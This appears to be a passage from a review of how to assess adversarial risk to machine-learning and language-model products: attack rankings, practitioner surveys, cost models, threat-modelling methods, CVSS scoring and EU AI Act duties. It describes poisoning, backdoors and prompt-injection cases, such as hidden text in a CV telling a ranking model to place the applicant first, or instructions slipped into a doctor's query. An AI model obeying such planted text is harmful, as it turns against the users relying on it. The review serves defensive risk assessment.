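Developers and researchers who worked closely with each product completed the questionnaire. They then saw the highest-ranked attacks and answered yes or no to whether these were the most serious. They agreed in all six cases, though the owners of the image ranker specifically endorsed only the top three. Shapira and colleagues do not say how many people took part.

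Three experts in attacks on machine learning also reviewed the results. They rated the top five attacks for each product, 30 in all, and gave an average of 9.2 out of 10 for the accuracy of the scores and 8.9 for the relevance of the attacks. The experts discussed their ratings and gave one joint set per product.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the experts and the owners saw FRAME's ranking before they judged it, and people find it easier to accept a plausible list than to produce a different one. The comparison would have been much more informative if the experts had ranked the attacks before seeing FRAME's list. Shapira and colleagues also didn't compare FRAME with a simpler method. Evasion by trial and error came first for five of the six products, so a template that put it first for every product would have been right almost as often. FRAME did find some differences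 between products, such as the backdoor in traffic steering and the greater importance of privacy for email.

The email malware filter closely resembles the phishing filter, and its results are odd. The top five attacks are three kinds of evasion, followed by reconstruction of the training data and membership inference. Poisoning is missing, although according to the description of the third attack, the system may unknowingly retrain on emails from the attacker, which is how an outsider could poison it. Poisoning may be missing because FRAME multiplies more answers for it than for evasion, and each answer below 1 reduces the result. Reconstruction scores 6.222, but this attacker sees only whether an email arrives, and it is hard to see how someone could recover other people's messages from that.

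The scores also give reason to doubt that the dataset distinguishes between emails, pictures and reviews. The email filter and the image ranker have the same top score, 7.48, and the two products that judge text on shopping sites both have 5.984, exactly 0.8 times as much. The simplest explanation is that FRAME used the same success rate for all four products and that they differed only in the owner's answer about severity. Nobody outside the project can check this, because Shapira and colleagues kept the owners' answers confidential.

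The experts found one gap in the questionnaire, which has no question about how many queries an attack needs. The number matters because monitoring may catch an attacker who sends thousands. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding such a question.

### Scores after a defence, and losses in money

FRAME does not recommend defences, and Shapira and colleagues leave that to later work. But they show how it could estimate the risk that remains after adversarial retraining, which means training the model on attacked examples. They multiply an attack's original score by its success rate against retrained models. For instance, an attack with a score of 6.0 and a 30% success rate after retraining gets a new score of 6.0 × 0.3 = 1.8.

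This counts the success rate twice, because the original score already includes the rate before retraining. If that rate was 75%, the new score should be 6.0 × 0.3 / 0.75, which is 2.4. In the paper's example, the two evasion attacks on the review scorer fall from first and second place to fourth and fifth. A corrected calculation might leave that order unchanged, but it would make the defence look less effective.

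*Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attack* (2026) uses ranges instead of single scores. Its Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws likelihoods and impacts at random from set ranges to produce a spread of possible losses. In a ransomware scenario involving a machine learning system, the expected loss was about $1.6 million a year. A manager can compare a sum of money, unlike a score of 6.0, with the cost of a defence, and the width of the spread shows how uncertain the estimate is. However, someone still has to choose the ranges, and an owner who cannot tell "easy" from "medium" will not find it easier to put a number on the chance of an attack.

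## Evidence on who attacks deployed systems and how

Loss simulations, FRAME scores and threat models all need an estimate of how likely an attack is as an input. Assessors of machine learning products have no equivalent of the annual break-in counts that insurers use to price burglary cover. They have a few surveys of practitioners, some collections of incidents, and two arguments about what the incidents mean.

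### What practitioners have reported

*Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) describes the survey of 28 organisations that preceded Microsoft's checklist. Most of the organisations were large, and 22 worked in sensitive fields such as health care, finance and government. The researchers interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each organisation. According to the paper's introduction, 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The figure in the results is 22 of 25, because it excludes three government organisations that did not answer satisfactorily. The introduction seems to count those three as lacking the tools.

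Only six organisations in the survey were ready to assign staff to the problem. Ten said poisoning was the attack that would affect them most, six chose model theft and two chose evasion. (The published votes add up to 29, although each organisation could pick only one attack.) The question was about impact, and nobody counted actual attacks, so an assessor cannot use this survey to rate poisoning as likely.

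Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues held 15 interviews at small European companies for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022). Participants drew the steps of one of their projects and marked where attacks might occur, before and after the interviewers described some attacks. They often confused attacks on models with ordinary intrusions. One took "backdoor" to mean a malicious software module. Seven doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability, and four saw the risk as somebody else's responsibility.

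One participant had seen "plenty of cases" in which common criminals exploited gaps in the AI or the processes around it to commit fraud, probably without knowing that researchers had a name for it. This is only one person's account, and companies with more to report may be less willing to participate. Two large multinationals refused to take part after assessing the risk.

Only Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, estimated how many practitioners had encountered attacks. They sent out an anonymous questionnaire and received 139 responses. Twenty-four people (17.3%) reported that somebody had circumvented one of their AI systems, but most of their descriptions had little to do with machine learning:

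| What they described | Reports |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breaches, probably not through a model | 6 |
| Other ordinary attacks, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Nothing clear enough to classify | 9 |

Even the five relevant reports are doubtful. Two of the three evasion cases were image recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In the third, job seekers spammed a recruitment system. One of the two poisoning reports was vague. In the other, a partner company's employees who labeled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. A team that relied on the Foundation's questions about who stands to gain could easily miss such a grudge.

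Five out of 139 is 3.6%, but this is not an annual rate of attack on products, because the question had no time limit and the respondents were people. Grosse and colleagues found the respondents through their own contacts and online communities, and as many as 35 may have been academics with no industry experience. Even in a random sample of this size, five reports would be consistent with a true share of about 1.5% to 8%. Respondents could also report only the attacks they had noticed.

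Practitioners' worries are a poor substitute for counts of actual attacks. Of the respondents, 49.6% thought an attack on their systems in the next 12 months was unlikely or very unlikely, and 17.2% thought it likely or very likely. Some reported high concern about an attack that the researchers had made up, although respondents overall were less concerned about it than about the real ones. The reasons respondents gave are more useful, because an assessor can check whether they hold for a given product. In 14 replies, respondents dismissed poisoning, saying outsiders could not access the training data, and in 11 they dismissed evasion, saying attackers could not access the inputs.

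*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), the latest study, adds little. The researchers surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023, and 15 students. Five of the professionals had come across a security issue related to machine learning in a project, but that could mean a flaw nobody had exploited. The researchers also found that people with a background in cybersecurity were more concerned about attacks on models, but the survey question behind this result, as printed, was whether machine learning is "essential in today's computer ecosystem".

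The students tried two security puzzles. In the harder one, they had 15 minutes to poison a bakery's chatbot, with access to its training data, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence about what an attacker could do in a month.

Changes since 2020 are hard to identify because the studies asked different kinds of people different questions, and Kakkad and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to generalise from. Their participants thought most about poisoning, as did Kumar's and Grosse's. Five of the eight professionals who had worked with neural networks thought poisoning best described what an attacker might do, and two chose evasion. None of the surveys shows whether attacks have become more common.

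### The case that attackers prefer simple tactics

Researchers who directly examined attackers' work found stronger evidence. In *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), who included staff from Meta and the security companies Norton and Robust Intelligence, argue that real attackers rarely compute gradients. A gradient shows how a tiny change to each part of an input would affect a model's output, and many research papers use it to calculate the change that fools the model. Attackers and defenders both have budgets, so attackers won't use a sophisticated method when guesswork succeeds, and defenders deal first with the attacks that are already getting through.

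In August 2022, the researchers searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. The search term "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They also examined logs from a commercial detector of phishing webpages, which in July 2022 analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that could be attempts at evasion. Besides the cropping, masking and blurring mentioned earlier, the attackers had altered or removed company names, and probably none of these changes required calculation.

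The sample is biased toward this conclusion, because it includes only pages that made the detector uncertain. If a well-calculated change had made the detector confidently accept a page, no analyst would have reviewed it. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot be sure, since a calculated change is very hard to distinguish from an educated guess. But the pages do show that criminals try to evade a deployed model and sometimes succeed, and they are much stronger evidence of this than any of the surveys.

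A product may also be harder to attack than its model. On Facebook, a spammer has to avoid being recognised as a script, get an account with permission to post, and behave enough like an ordinary user before a classifier evaluates the content. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer blocked them. An attack that evades the classifier in a laboratory may therefore fail on the product. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only 20% included experiments on real systems. Success rates from such papers, like those in FRAME's dataset, are also no evidence of how often anyone attacks a deployed product.

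The number of queries an attack needs can also be a misleading measure of effort. In a 2021 contest to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, the two winners needed 320 queries but made their last submission on day 42. A contestant working alone needed 608 queries but finished on day 12. The question about queries that FRAME's reviewers wanted would therefore not show how much work an attack takes.

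Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at Sophos, another security company, who thought that the expensive part for a criminal was building a tool to produce many varied attacks. If such tools became cheap, the argument that cost keeps attacks simple would imply that attacks will become more elaborate.

### Managing the risk without a robust model

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023, revised 2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most organisations would do better to change the product around a model than to train a robust model, which is one that attackers cannot easily fool. Training a robust model can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary one, and the result usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

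They support this with a simple cost model. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. Assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as anything else. Leaving out training, the two models cost the same when:

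cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

If both kinds of error cost the same, this simplifies to z = Ap. When the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model is worth having only if it is at least 94.05% accurate. The cost of training raises this minimum.

The result depends heavily on p and the cost of an attack, which an assessor may not know. If an attack costs cₐ and an ordinary error costs cₙ, the break-even point is z = cₐpA / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp). When an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the robust model can lose 8.7 percentage points of accuracy and still break even. When an attack costs 100 times as much, the model can lose almost 48 points. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that won't return it.

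They also rate each type of attack for an average company, using their own judgement:

| Attack | Attacker with partial or little knowledge | Attacker who knows everything |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Realistic | Impractical |
| Inversion and extraction | Solvable by other means | Impractical |
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Impractical |

The rating for poisoning is too low for some products. Raff and colleagues looked for cases of poisoning by attackers with little knowledge of the system and found none, but they excluded attacks that didn't use machine learning. That excluded the attack on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users, who taught it to post racist messages. It would also exclude many of the simple attacks that Apruzzese and colleagues consider normal.

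Eight case studies remained. Six were research or flaws that outsiders had reported, and another was Google's accusation that Microsoft's Bing had copied its search results. In the last, which was plainly criminal, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past face recognition at a government tax office in China and obtained $77 million through false invoices. Raff and colleagues would have reduced this risk by registering people in person and giving them cryptographic keys, rather than by improving the face recognition model.

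Their procedure for managers is meant for organisations that offer attackers a large reward, supply models to others, or belong to or serve a government:

1. Review every application that uses machine learning, list the plausible attacks and the circumstances in which they could happen, and identify the models at greatest risk.
2. Make those models more robust, using knowledge of the specific problem where possible, because this can work better and cost less than a general defence.
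3. Change the process or surroundings to make attacks rarer or less harmful. Microsoft could have had people review Tay's new data and each update before release, for example.

Other organisations can rely mainly on design. They can make access harder, add hand-written rules, replace the model regularly so that old attacks stop working, and check a random sample of its predictions by hand. Raff and colleagues still want companies to include robustness in their long-term plans, because the model will eventually become the easiest target as ordinary security improves.

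### Whether this applies to assistants

The cases above involve classifiers, translation and search products, and systems that recognise people. None involves an assistant that reads untrusted text and uses tools, so the comparison here is based on how such assistants work, not on recorded attacks.

The claim that attackers prefer simple tactics applies well to assistants. An indirect prompt injection can be ordinary sentences in an email, which take almost no effort to write and require no knowledge of gradients. But simple tactics do more damage against assistants, because a message that fools the mail assistant described earlier can do harm without anyone clicking on anything, whereas a phishing message that gets past a filter reaches one inbox and someone still has to fall for it.

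Layers like Facebook's would also help less. They look for scripts, fake accounts and odd behaviour, but in an indirect injection the attacker only has to send an email, and the person using the assistant is a genuine employee who behaves normally. For the same reason, Raff and colleagues' advice to make access harder, such as by requiring a credit card, would restrict legitimate users rather than the attacker. The practitioners who dismissed evasion did so on the grounds that nobody could reach their inputs, which would not be true of an assistant that reads incoming mail.

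The broader advice to rely on product design still holds, and the case for it is stronger for assistants than for classifiers. A manager can choose between paying for a robust classifier and redesigning the product, but there may be no sufficiently robust model to buy for an assistant, so limits on its tools and human approval of risky actions become the main protection. The cost model is also harder to apply to assistants, because the cost of an attack depends on what the assistant is allowed to do and can change as soon as someone gives it a new tool.

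Vendors' security advisories and official incident reports support different claims about attacks on assistants. An advisory about a flaw that a researcher reported can show that an attack worked on a real product and what it could have exposed, but not whether criminals used the flaw before the fix, unless the vendor says so. An incident report that confirms a theft shows that an attack happened, but it doesn't show how often to expect another.

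### What to write under likelihood

Likelihood depends on whether anyone will try an attack and whether it would work, and assessors should assess these separately. Kumar and colleagues recommend red teaming as a way to assess likelihood, but a red team can only show whether an attack would work, because its members attack the product whether or not anyone else would.

A record with no attacks is limited evidence that attacks are rare. If attacks occur independently at a steady rate, and a company would have noticed any that occurred, then seeing none in three years allows it to be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one a year. For other periods, the upper limit on the yearly rate is about 3 divided by the number of years observed.

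Raff and colleagues point out that random checks of the product's predictions can also put an upper limit on p. If people carefully check 3,000 randomly chosen inputs and find no attacks, the company can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 0.1% of inputs. This is useful for common attacks like evasion, but much less so for a backdoor, where a few poisoned messages could be enough to plant it and a checker might not recognise them.

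For the phishing filter and the mail assistant, honest entries might look like this, assuming that the red team has tested only the filter:

| Attack | Will anyone try? | Would it work? | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion of the filter | Yes; staff regularly report phishing that got through | 60 of 500 test messages got through | Almost certain |
| Backdoor in the filter | No known attempt, but anyone can send mail that enters the weekly retraining | Not tested | Unknown; treat as possible |
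| Indirect injection of the assistant | Probably; anyone can send it text at almost no cost | Not tested; current defences are incomplete | Likely, on judgement alone |

When nobody has investigated an attack, "unknown" is a better entry than "low", which suggests that somebody has already ruled the attack out. A manager who sees "unknown" can tell that a test might be worth paying for. If a form accepts only a rating, the assessor can enter the highest one that the evidence doesn't exclude and give the reason beside it. Each entry also needs a date and a note of what changes would make it outdated, such as letting the assistant send mail without approval.

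## Threat modelling tried on two systems built with language models

The likelihood table has only one entry for the mail assistant, and its owner would need a threat model to find other possible attacks. In 2026, two groups tried threat modelling on systems built with language models. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three methods to a small company's system that reads customers' email and writes market reports. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) follows attacks on a healthcare assistant from entry to harm and scores them.

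### The email system and the three methods

The company's system reads emails and PDF attachments from customers, combines them with stored records and produces reports for each customer. It also registers customers and runs a dashboard. The company uses language models hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud service and does not develop its own.

The data-flow diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties. With the STRIDE mapping given earlier, an analyst would have to consider 166 combinations, almost four times as many as for the phishing filter. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues therefore analysed only the processes that use a language model, along with the data flowing into and out of them. They count three such processes in their description of the system but analyse four: reading PDFs, processing emails, preparing customer records and writing reports.

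They screened 337 papers, kept eight, and chose three methods from those. The AI-as-a-Service framework comes from *Threat Modeling of AI-as-a-Service Framework* (2024), in which researchers at Ericsson analysed AI services on future 6G phone networks. The analyst sorts a system's assets into data, models, environment and processes, then looks up the threats and mitigations for each group under STRIDE headings. The listed threats include evasion, model poisoning, inversion, membership inference and extraction, but not prompt injection.

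Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss (2024), in *ADMIn*, start from a ready-made diagram of how organisations build and run AI software. The analyst deletes any stages that don't apply and checks the rest against nine types of attack:

| Target | Types of attack |
|---|---|
| Data | Exfiltration; poisoning |
| Model | Poisoning of the model itself; policy exfiltration (learning the rules that a model enforces); extraction |
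| Inputs | Prompt injection; denial of service; evasion; interception |

ThreatFinderAI is an open-source tool that von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024) describe in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*. It has seven steps:

1. The user chooses the most important asset and what to protect about it, such as the confidentiality of customer data.
2. The user draws the system with a set of 72 symbols for AI assets.
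3. The tool reads the assets from the drawing.
4. It looks up threats to those assets in lists from MITRE ATLAS, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the OWASP AI Exchange, a guide from an organisation of software security practitioners.
5. The user discards the threats that don't matter.
6. The tool suggests controls.
7. Experts estimate how often each harm might occur and what it would cost, and a simulation turns their estimates into a range of losses.

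The simulation in the last step probably overstates losses, so its results need checking. In a trial at a law firm considering a language model for drafting letters, the estimates for lost customers were 0 to 5 incidents in ten years, each costing 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs. Five incidents at the highest cost would total 2.5 million francs, but the simulation gave a pessimistic loss of 2.67 million, which one run in five should exceed. The other two scenarios have the same problem.

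### What the researchers found with each method

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared the results with the OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications, a list of the main risks in such products:

| OWASP category | Meaning | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Outputs reveal private data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
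| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Models or software from elsewhere contain weaknesses | No | No | No |
| Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the data or the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | The model has more power to act than it needs | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | The model reveals its developer's instructions | No | No | No |
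| Vector and embedding weaknesses | The store that a model searches for relevant text has flaws | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | People rely on false outputs | No | No | No |
| Unbounded consumption | Excessive use makes the service slow or expensive | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The AI-as-a-Service framework covered three of the nine applicable categories, while ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI covered the same four. All three methods missed the other five.

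Failing to identify misinformation matters least for adversarial risk, because much of it is error that no attacker caused. Failing to identify improper output handling and excessive agency is more serious, because these weaknesses determine how much damage a prompt injection can do. Suppose a customer sends a PDF with hidden instructions, the model puts a malicious link in a report, and the dashboard displays it. An analyst using ADMIn or ThreatFinderAI would find the injection but might not trace its effects to the dashboard. The methods may not be the only reason for these omissions, because Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues had left the dashboard out of their analysis.

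The comparison also depends on how threats were matched to categories. Its "data poisoning" category includes feeding false data into the system at the time of use, which is not poisoning in the sense used here. Other categories were matched more strictly, and a cell was left blank if the match was unclear. ADMIn's policy exfiltration overlaps with system prompt leakage, since a developer's instructions often contain the rules that the model enforces. A more generous reader could have given ADMIn five categories.

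The table also can't show whether the threats were correct or serious. Scandariato and colleagues counted both false and missed threats in their study of STRIDE, but nobody did so here.

### What seven developers thought

Seven of the company's developers rated each method on seven points, including usefulness and effort. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on every point, perhaps because it was the only method with a tool. All three methods scored lowest on threats that involve people's behaviour, such as relying too much on a model's output.

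ADMIn scored below the AI-as-a-Service framework for identifying important threats and for revealing threats that the developers would have missed. Oddly, only ADMIn of the two covers prompt injection, which the developers consistently named among the most valuable findings. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest that ADMIn's attacks on models seemed irrelevant to a company that doesn't build any, and that its entries were less detailed. The company preferred both of the asset-based methods to ADMIn, although Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss had argued that ADMIn would be more suitable than such methods for organisations that use AI software.

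The ratings are weak evidence, since they come from seven colleagues and concern a single system. The developers also hadn't used the methods and had only read a report with the researchers' description of each method and its results, so their ratings for effort are guesses.

Their suggestions are more useful because developers know their own routines. After reading three threat models, they asked for checklist-style templates, short training sessions, clear ownership of each threat, and a link to the system where they already track their work.

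### An attack on a healthcare assistant

The healthcare assistant answers questions from patients and clinicians and can use patients' records. It is a representative design rather than a particular hospital's product. An orchestrator, software that plans tasks and passes data between components, connects the language model to a web application, the records, and outside services such as translators and medical knowledge bases.

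In earlier work, Nagaraja and Bahsi applied STRIDE to a data-flow diagram of this system and built a list of threats from MITRE ATLAS, the OWASP Top 10 and conventional attacks. They then arranged the threats in attack-defence trees, which have the attacker's goal at the top, the ways to reach it below, and each defence attached to the step it makes harder. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), their related paper on the same system, explains that they added this step because conventional threat modelling often produces threats too vague for anyone to judge their likelihood and impact.

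The three trees cover interference with medical treatment, leaks of patient records, and loss of access to records. On one path in the treatment tree, an attacker infects a doctor's computer with malware and adds instructions to the doctor's question before it reaches the model. The model follows the instructions and gives the doctor harmful advice.

Nagaraja and Bahsi score each path with version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard that security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. They first calculate how easy each step is:

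E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

AV (attack vector) is how close the attacker has to be, AC is the complexity of the attack, PR is the privileges it requires, and UI is whether a legitimate user has to do something. Each possible answer has a fixed value, and higher values mean an easier attack. To score the infected computer, Nagaraja and Bahsi took the answers from published flaws in other products. The attack works over a network, has low complexity, and requires neither privileges nor action by a user, so E is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89.

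The tree contains four other ways to gain control of what reaches the model:

| Way in | E |
|---|---|
| Infected computer | 3.89 |
| Hijacked user account | 2.84 |
| Malicious user | 2.84 |
| Intercepted connection | 2.22 |
| Stolen key to the system's programming interface | 2.07 |

The attacker needs only one of these and would choose the easiest, so this stage scores 3.89. The injection also scores 3.89. When one step must follow another, Nagaraja and Bahsi take the lower score, reasoning that the harder step limits the attacker. The whole path therefore scores 3.89 for ease.

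They add the impact only at the top of the tree, so that they don't count the same harm at every step:

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

C, I and A measure the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. For altered medical advice, I is 0.56 and C and A are zero, so the impact is 3.60. Adding 3.89 and rounding up gives a score of 7.5, which CVSS classes as high.

### Comparing defences by cost

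A control changes one or more of the answers in the formula. Multi-factor login, for example, raises the privileges needed to hijack an account. Nagaraja and Bahsi also give each control a cost level from 1 to 4, based on engineering effort, infrastructure, day-to-day operation and inconvenience to users. They compare these sets of defences against prompt injection:

| Defences | Ease of the path | Final score | Cost levels |
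|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 | None |
| Accept sessions only from approved devices | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden all five ways in | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Filter and restructure prompts | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Harden all five ways in and require human approval of high-impact actions | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

The tree helps explain these results. Protecting the computers achieves little on its own because the attacker can hijack an account instead. A checklist would show that the new control is present but not that this other route remains.

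The cost column is misleading, though, because it gives the range of cost levels in each set of controls rather than their total. Hardening all five ways in takes six controls, including the device check at level 3, yet its range of 2–3 makes it look no more expensive than the device check alone. A manager therefore cannot use the column to work out which set gives the most protection for the money.

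Human approval doesn't change the score because the score depends only on the harder step, and getting in is already harder than the injection. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this an advantage because it warns organisations against duplicating protection, although they still see value in human approval as a last resort. But an attacker has to get through both steps. If the injection succeeds 20% of the time and getting in succeeds 10% of the time, independently, the attack works 2% of the time. Reducing the 20% to 10% would halve the attacker's chances without changing the score.

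Nagaraja and Bahsi's treatment of indirect injection has a more serious problem. They put the attack below the same five entry points, as if the attacker first had to take over a user's connection to the model. Someone who plants instructions in an outside medical knowledge base doesn't need any of the five. If the hospital hardened all of them, the score would fall from 7.5 to 5.3, but this attack would be no harder.

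### Whether CVSS suits attacks that sometimes fail

The CVSS formula has no term for how often an attack works. This matters little for many software flaws, which an attacker can exploit reliably under the right conditions, but the same injected text may work on a language model on one attempt and fail on the next. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) argues more broadly that threat modelling methods for finding deterministic flaws do not carry over to failures that depend on probability.

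Complexity is the part of the formula closest to a success rate, but it can only be low or high. Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that rewriting prompts into a standard form raises the complexity of an injection from low to high, which lowers its E from 3.89 to 2.22. The reduction would be the same whether the measure cut the attack success rate from 50% to 40% or to 1%. The two other measures in their set of prompt defences don't lower the score because complexity is already high.

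The formula also ignores repeated attempts, although a low success rate offers little protection when each attempt costs the attacker only one email.

CVSS scores also barely differ between attacks. Nagaraja and Bahsi cite *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) for the finding that version 3.1 scores vary too little between individual attacks on language models. They expected scores for whole paths to vary more, but 13 of the 15 main branches in their three trees scored 7.5. They attribute this partly to their choice of attacks that are easy to carry out over a network, and argue that the trees and the changes after each defence are more informative than the scores. That is fair, but a manager with 13 equal scores still needs another way to decide which attack to deal with first.

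The scores are also similar because all three goals have an impact of 3.60, so changing a patient's treatment counts as no worse than making a record unavailable. Nagaraja and Bahsi suggest moving to CVSS 4.0, which can take safety into account, but it too uses categories rather than success rates.

CVSS is reasonable for steps such as hijacking an account, which resemble the flaws it was designed to rate. A team would learn more about the injection itself from a test. *STRIDE-AI* recommends Garak, a tool that sends a model known prompts for getting around its restrictions. The team could record the prompts' success rate next to the CVSS score, with the number of attempts and the date.

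### How much depends on the threat list

The AI-as-a-Service framework missed prompt injection because the attack isn't on its list. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI covered the same categories, although ADMIn uses a table of nine attacks and ThreatFinderAI uses a drawing tool linked to three large catalogues. For this system, whether a method listed prompt injection mattered more than how the analyst worked. The evidence is limited because the methods were checked against the OWASP Top 10, which is also a list, so overlooking an attack that it omits would not have counted against any method.

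A long list can help people with little security training. ThreatFinderAI's catalogues contain 96 threats, including all 44 that four experts found in a healthcare data platform. When seven people without security knowledge used the tool on the same platform, four of them, including a pharmacist, identified every relevant threat. But anyone who accepted all 96 suggestions would also have identified every relevant threat, and von der Assen and colleagues don't report how many irrelevant ones the participants kept. ThreatFinderAI's users mainly have to decide which suggestions to discard, unlike Scandariato's students, who mostly erred by missing threats.

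At the law firm, the system's architect had never used the OWASP AI Exchange but chose it over the tool's other lists because the name OWASP was familiar. The architect then filtered the list by confidentiality and stage of development, which left three threats. None was prompt injection, although the planned system would take case files from an outside supplier. Someone who read only the finished threat model would not know whether prompt injection was missing from the list or had been filtered out.

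Lists also go out of date. ThreatFinderAI holds its own copies of the catalogues, so somebody has to update them as MITRE adds to ATLAS each month. *ASTRIDE* (2025) extends STRIDE with a category for attacks on AI agents, which helps until researchers find attacks that don't fit it. The method in *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) is more flexible. Defenders record what an attacker could gain control of in their system, keep a separate database of what each known attack requires, and use software to match the two. They can then add a new attack to the database without repeating their analysis of the system.

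A team also has to work out which entries apply to its product. In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) sort threats by the kinds of system they affect. They consider design choices such as where prompts come from and whether the model keeps learning. The email company could use such a guide to put threats from customers' messages ahead of threats to training.

Nagaraja and Bahsi's score for an attack path can fall when an analyst lists more ways in. They give the injection the complexity rating that is most common among the ways in, and they count a tie as high. Four of their five ways in have low complexity. If an analyst thought of three more, all with high complexity, the ratings would be tied at four each and the injection's complexity would change to high. The path's final score would then fall from 7.5 to 5.9, so the system would appear safer even though the attacker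 had more options.

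## What European and British rules require to be written down

The email company and the hospital in the last section could analyse their systems however they liked. But from December 2027, the EU AI Act will require companies that sell certain kinds of AI system in the EU to document risks and protect their systems against attacks that it names. The UK has a voluntary code, which became the basis of a European standard. None of these texts prescribes a method such as STRIDE, so a company has to work out whether a completed form is enough.

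### Which products the AI Act covers, and from when

The duties described here apply only to high-risk systems and fall on providers, the companies that develop an AI system and sell it or put it into use under their own name. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product.

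The phishing filter would normally fall under neither annex, but a system that ranks job applicants' CVs falls under Annex III. Providers can claim an exemption for an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people, as a CV ranker does. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons before release.

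The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Its recitals also provide for the Commission to limit particular duties where product law already gives equivalent protection (European Parliament and Council, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A medical device company should therefore check for such a limit before it designs its records.

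### Attacks under Articles 9 and 15

Suppose a company sells a CV ranker built on a language model. An applicant could hide white text in their CV that instructs the model to rank them first.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers need measures against evasion, "confidentiality attacks", model flaws, and poisoning of training data or pre-trained components. The list doesn't include prompt injection, but hiding text in an input to change the output is plainly an outsider's attempt to alter it. The Act doesn't define "confidentiality attacks", but the term presumably covers inference, inversion and extraction.

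Article 15 concerns the system's defences. The duty to keep a record of risks comes from Article 9, under which the provider must have a risk management system that is "established, implemented, documented and maintained". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text, which has four steps:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
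2. Estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate other risks that emerge from monitoring after release.
4. Adopt measures against the risks from step 1.

None of the steps mentions attackers. The better reading is that the doctored CV belongs in step 1, because an employer who ranks it is using the product as intended. But a provider could classify it as misuse, which appears only in step 2, and then argue that step 4 doesn't apply. The risk record might then contain no measure against the attack, although Article 15 would call for protection under either reading.

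Article 9 is also limited to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Poisoning that made the ranker reject women would clearly count. Extraction might harm only the vendor, in which case Article 9 would not require a record of it, although Article 15 probably requires protection against it. The doctored CV is less certain because it deprives other applicants of a fair chance, but a provider might see it as a loss to the employer instead.

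Article 9 is also limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A provider would have a weak case for leaving out prompt injection on the grounds that no known defence stops it completely, because the provider can still strip hidden text from CVs and warn employers about the remaining risk.

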